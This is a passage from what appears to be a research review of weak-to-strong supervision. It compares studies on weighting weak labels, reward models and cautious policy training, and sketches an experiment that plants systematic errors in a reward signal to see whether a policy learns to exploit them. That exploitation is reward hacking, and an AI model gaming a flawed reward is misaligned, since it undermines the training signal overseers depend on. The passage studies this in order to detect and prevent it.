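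The evidence has several weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run. The evaluation measured how often a reward model preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's, and that reward model may share some of the weak model's preferences. The starting models also differed, because each was first trained on the answers its own labeller preferred. A weight between 0 and 1 does not necessarily match how often the label is right, though Afzali and colleagues call their weights well calibrated.

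Cui and colleagues trained a policy on a narrower task, extracting details such as restaurant names from requests to a home assistant. Their Bayesian method gave a PGR of 0.67. The student then wrote several outputs for each request, the weak models picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the student on these pairs using DPO with label smoothing. PGR rose to 0.71, but the underlying score rose only from 0.721 to 0.724. Label smoothing assumed the same error rate for every pair, so training was no more cautious on outputs the student was uncertain about.

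The table shows which parts of the proposal each study included. Yan and colleagues trained a policy partly on the lowest score from an uncertain reward model, but did not study weak supervision.

| Study | Confidence in weak labels | Strong reward model trained on weak labels | Policy training | More caution where the reward is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Functions* | Yes | No | GRPO | No |
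| Afzali and colleagues | Yes | No | DPO | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | No | DPO | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Smaller than one of its supervisors | None (best of 8) | No |
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | No | Yes | None (best of 4) | No |
| Yan and colleagues | No | No | PPO | Yes |

Developers could test the full chain by adapting an experiment that Anthropic outlines for studying flawed rewards. In that experiment, researchers take a task whose true reward is available and deliberately add systematic errors to the training signal. They make sure the model understands these errors, for example by describing them in its prompt, then train it and measure the true reward. Developers could give a weak supervisor confident mistakes that share a feature, such as the famous theorem, and train a strong reward model on the supervisor's weighted labels. They could then check whether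 the reward model is uncertain about answers with that feature and whether a cautiously trained policy still learns to write them.
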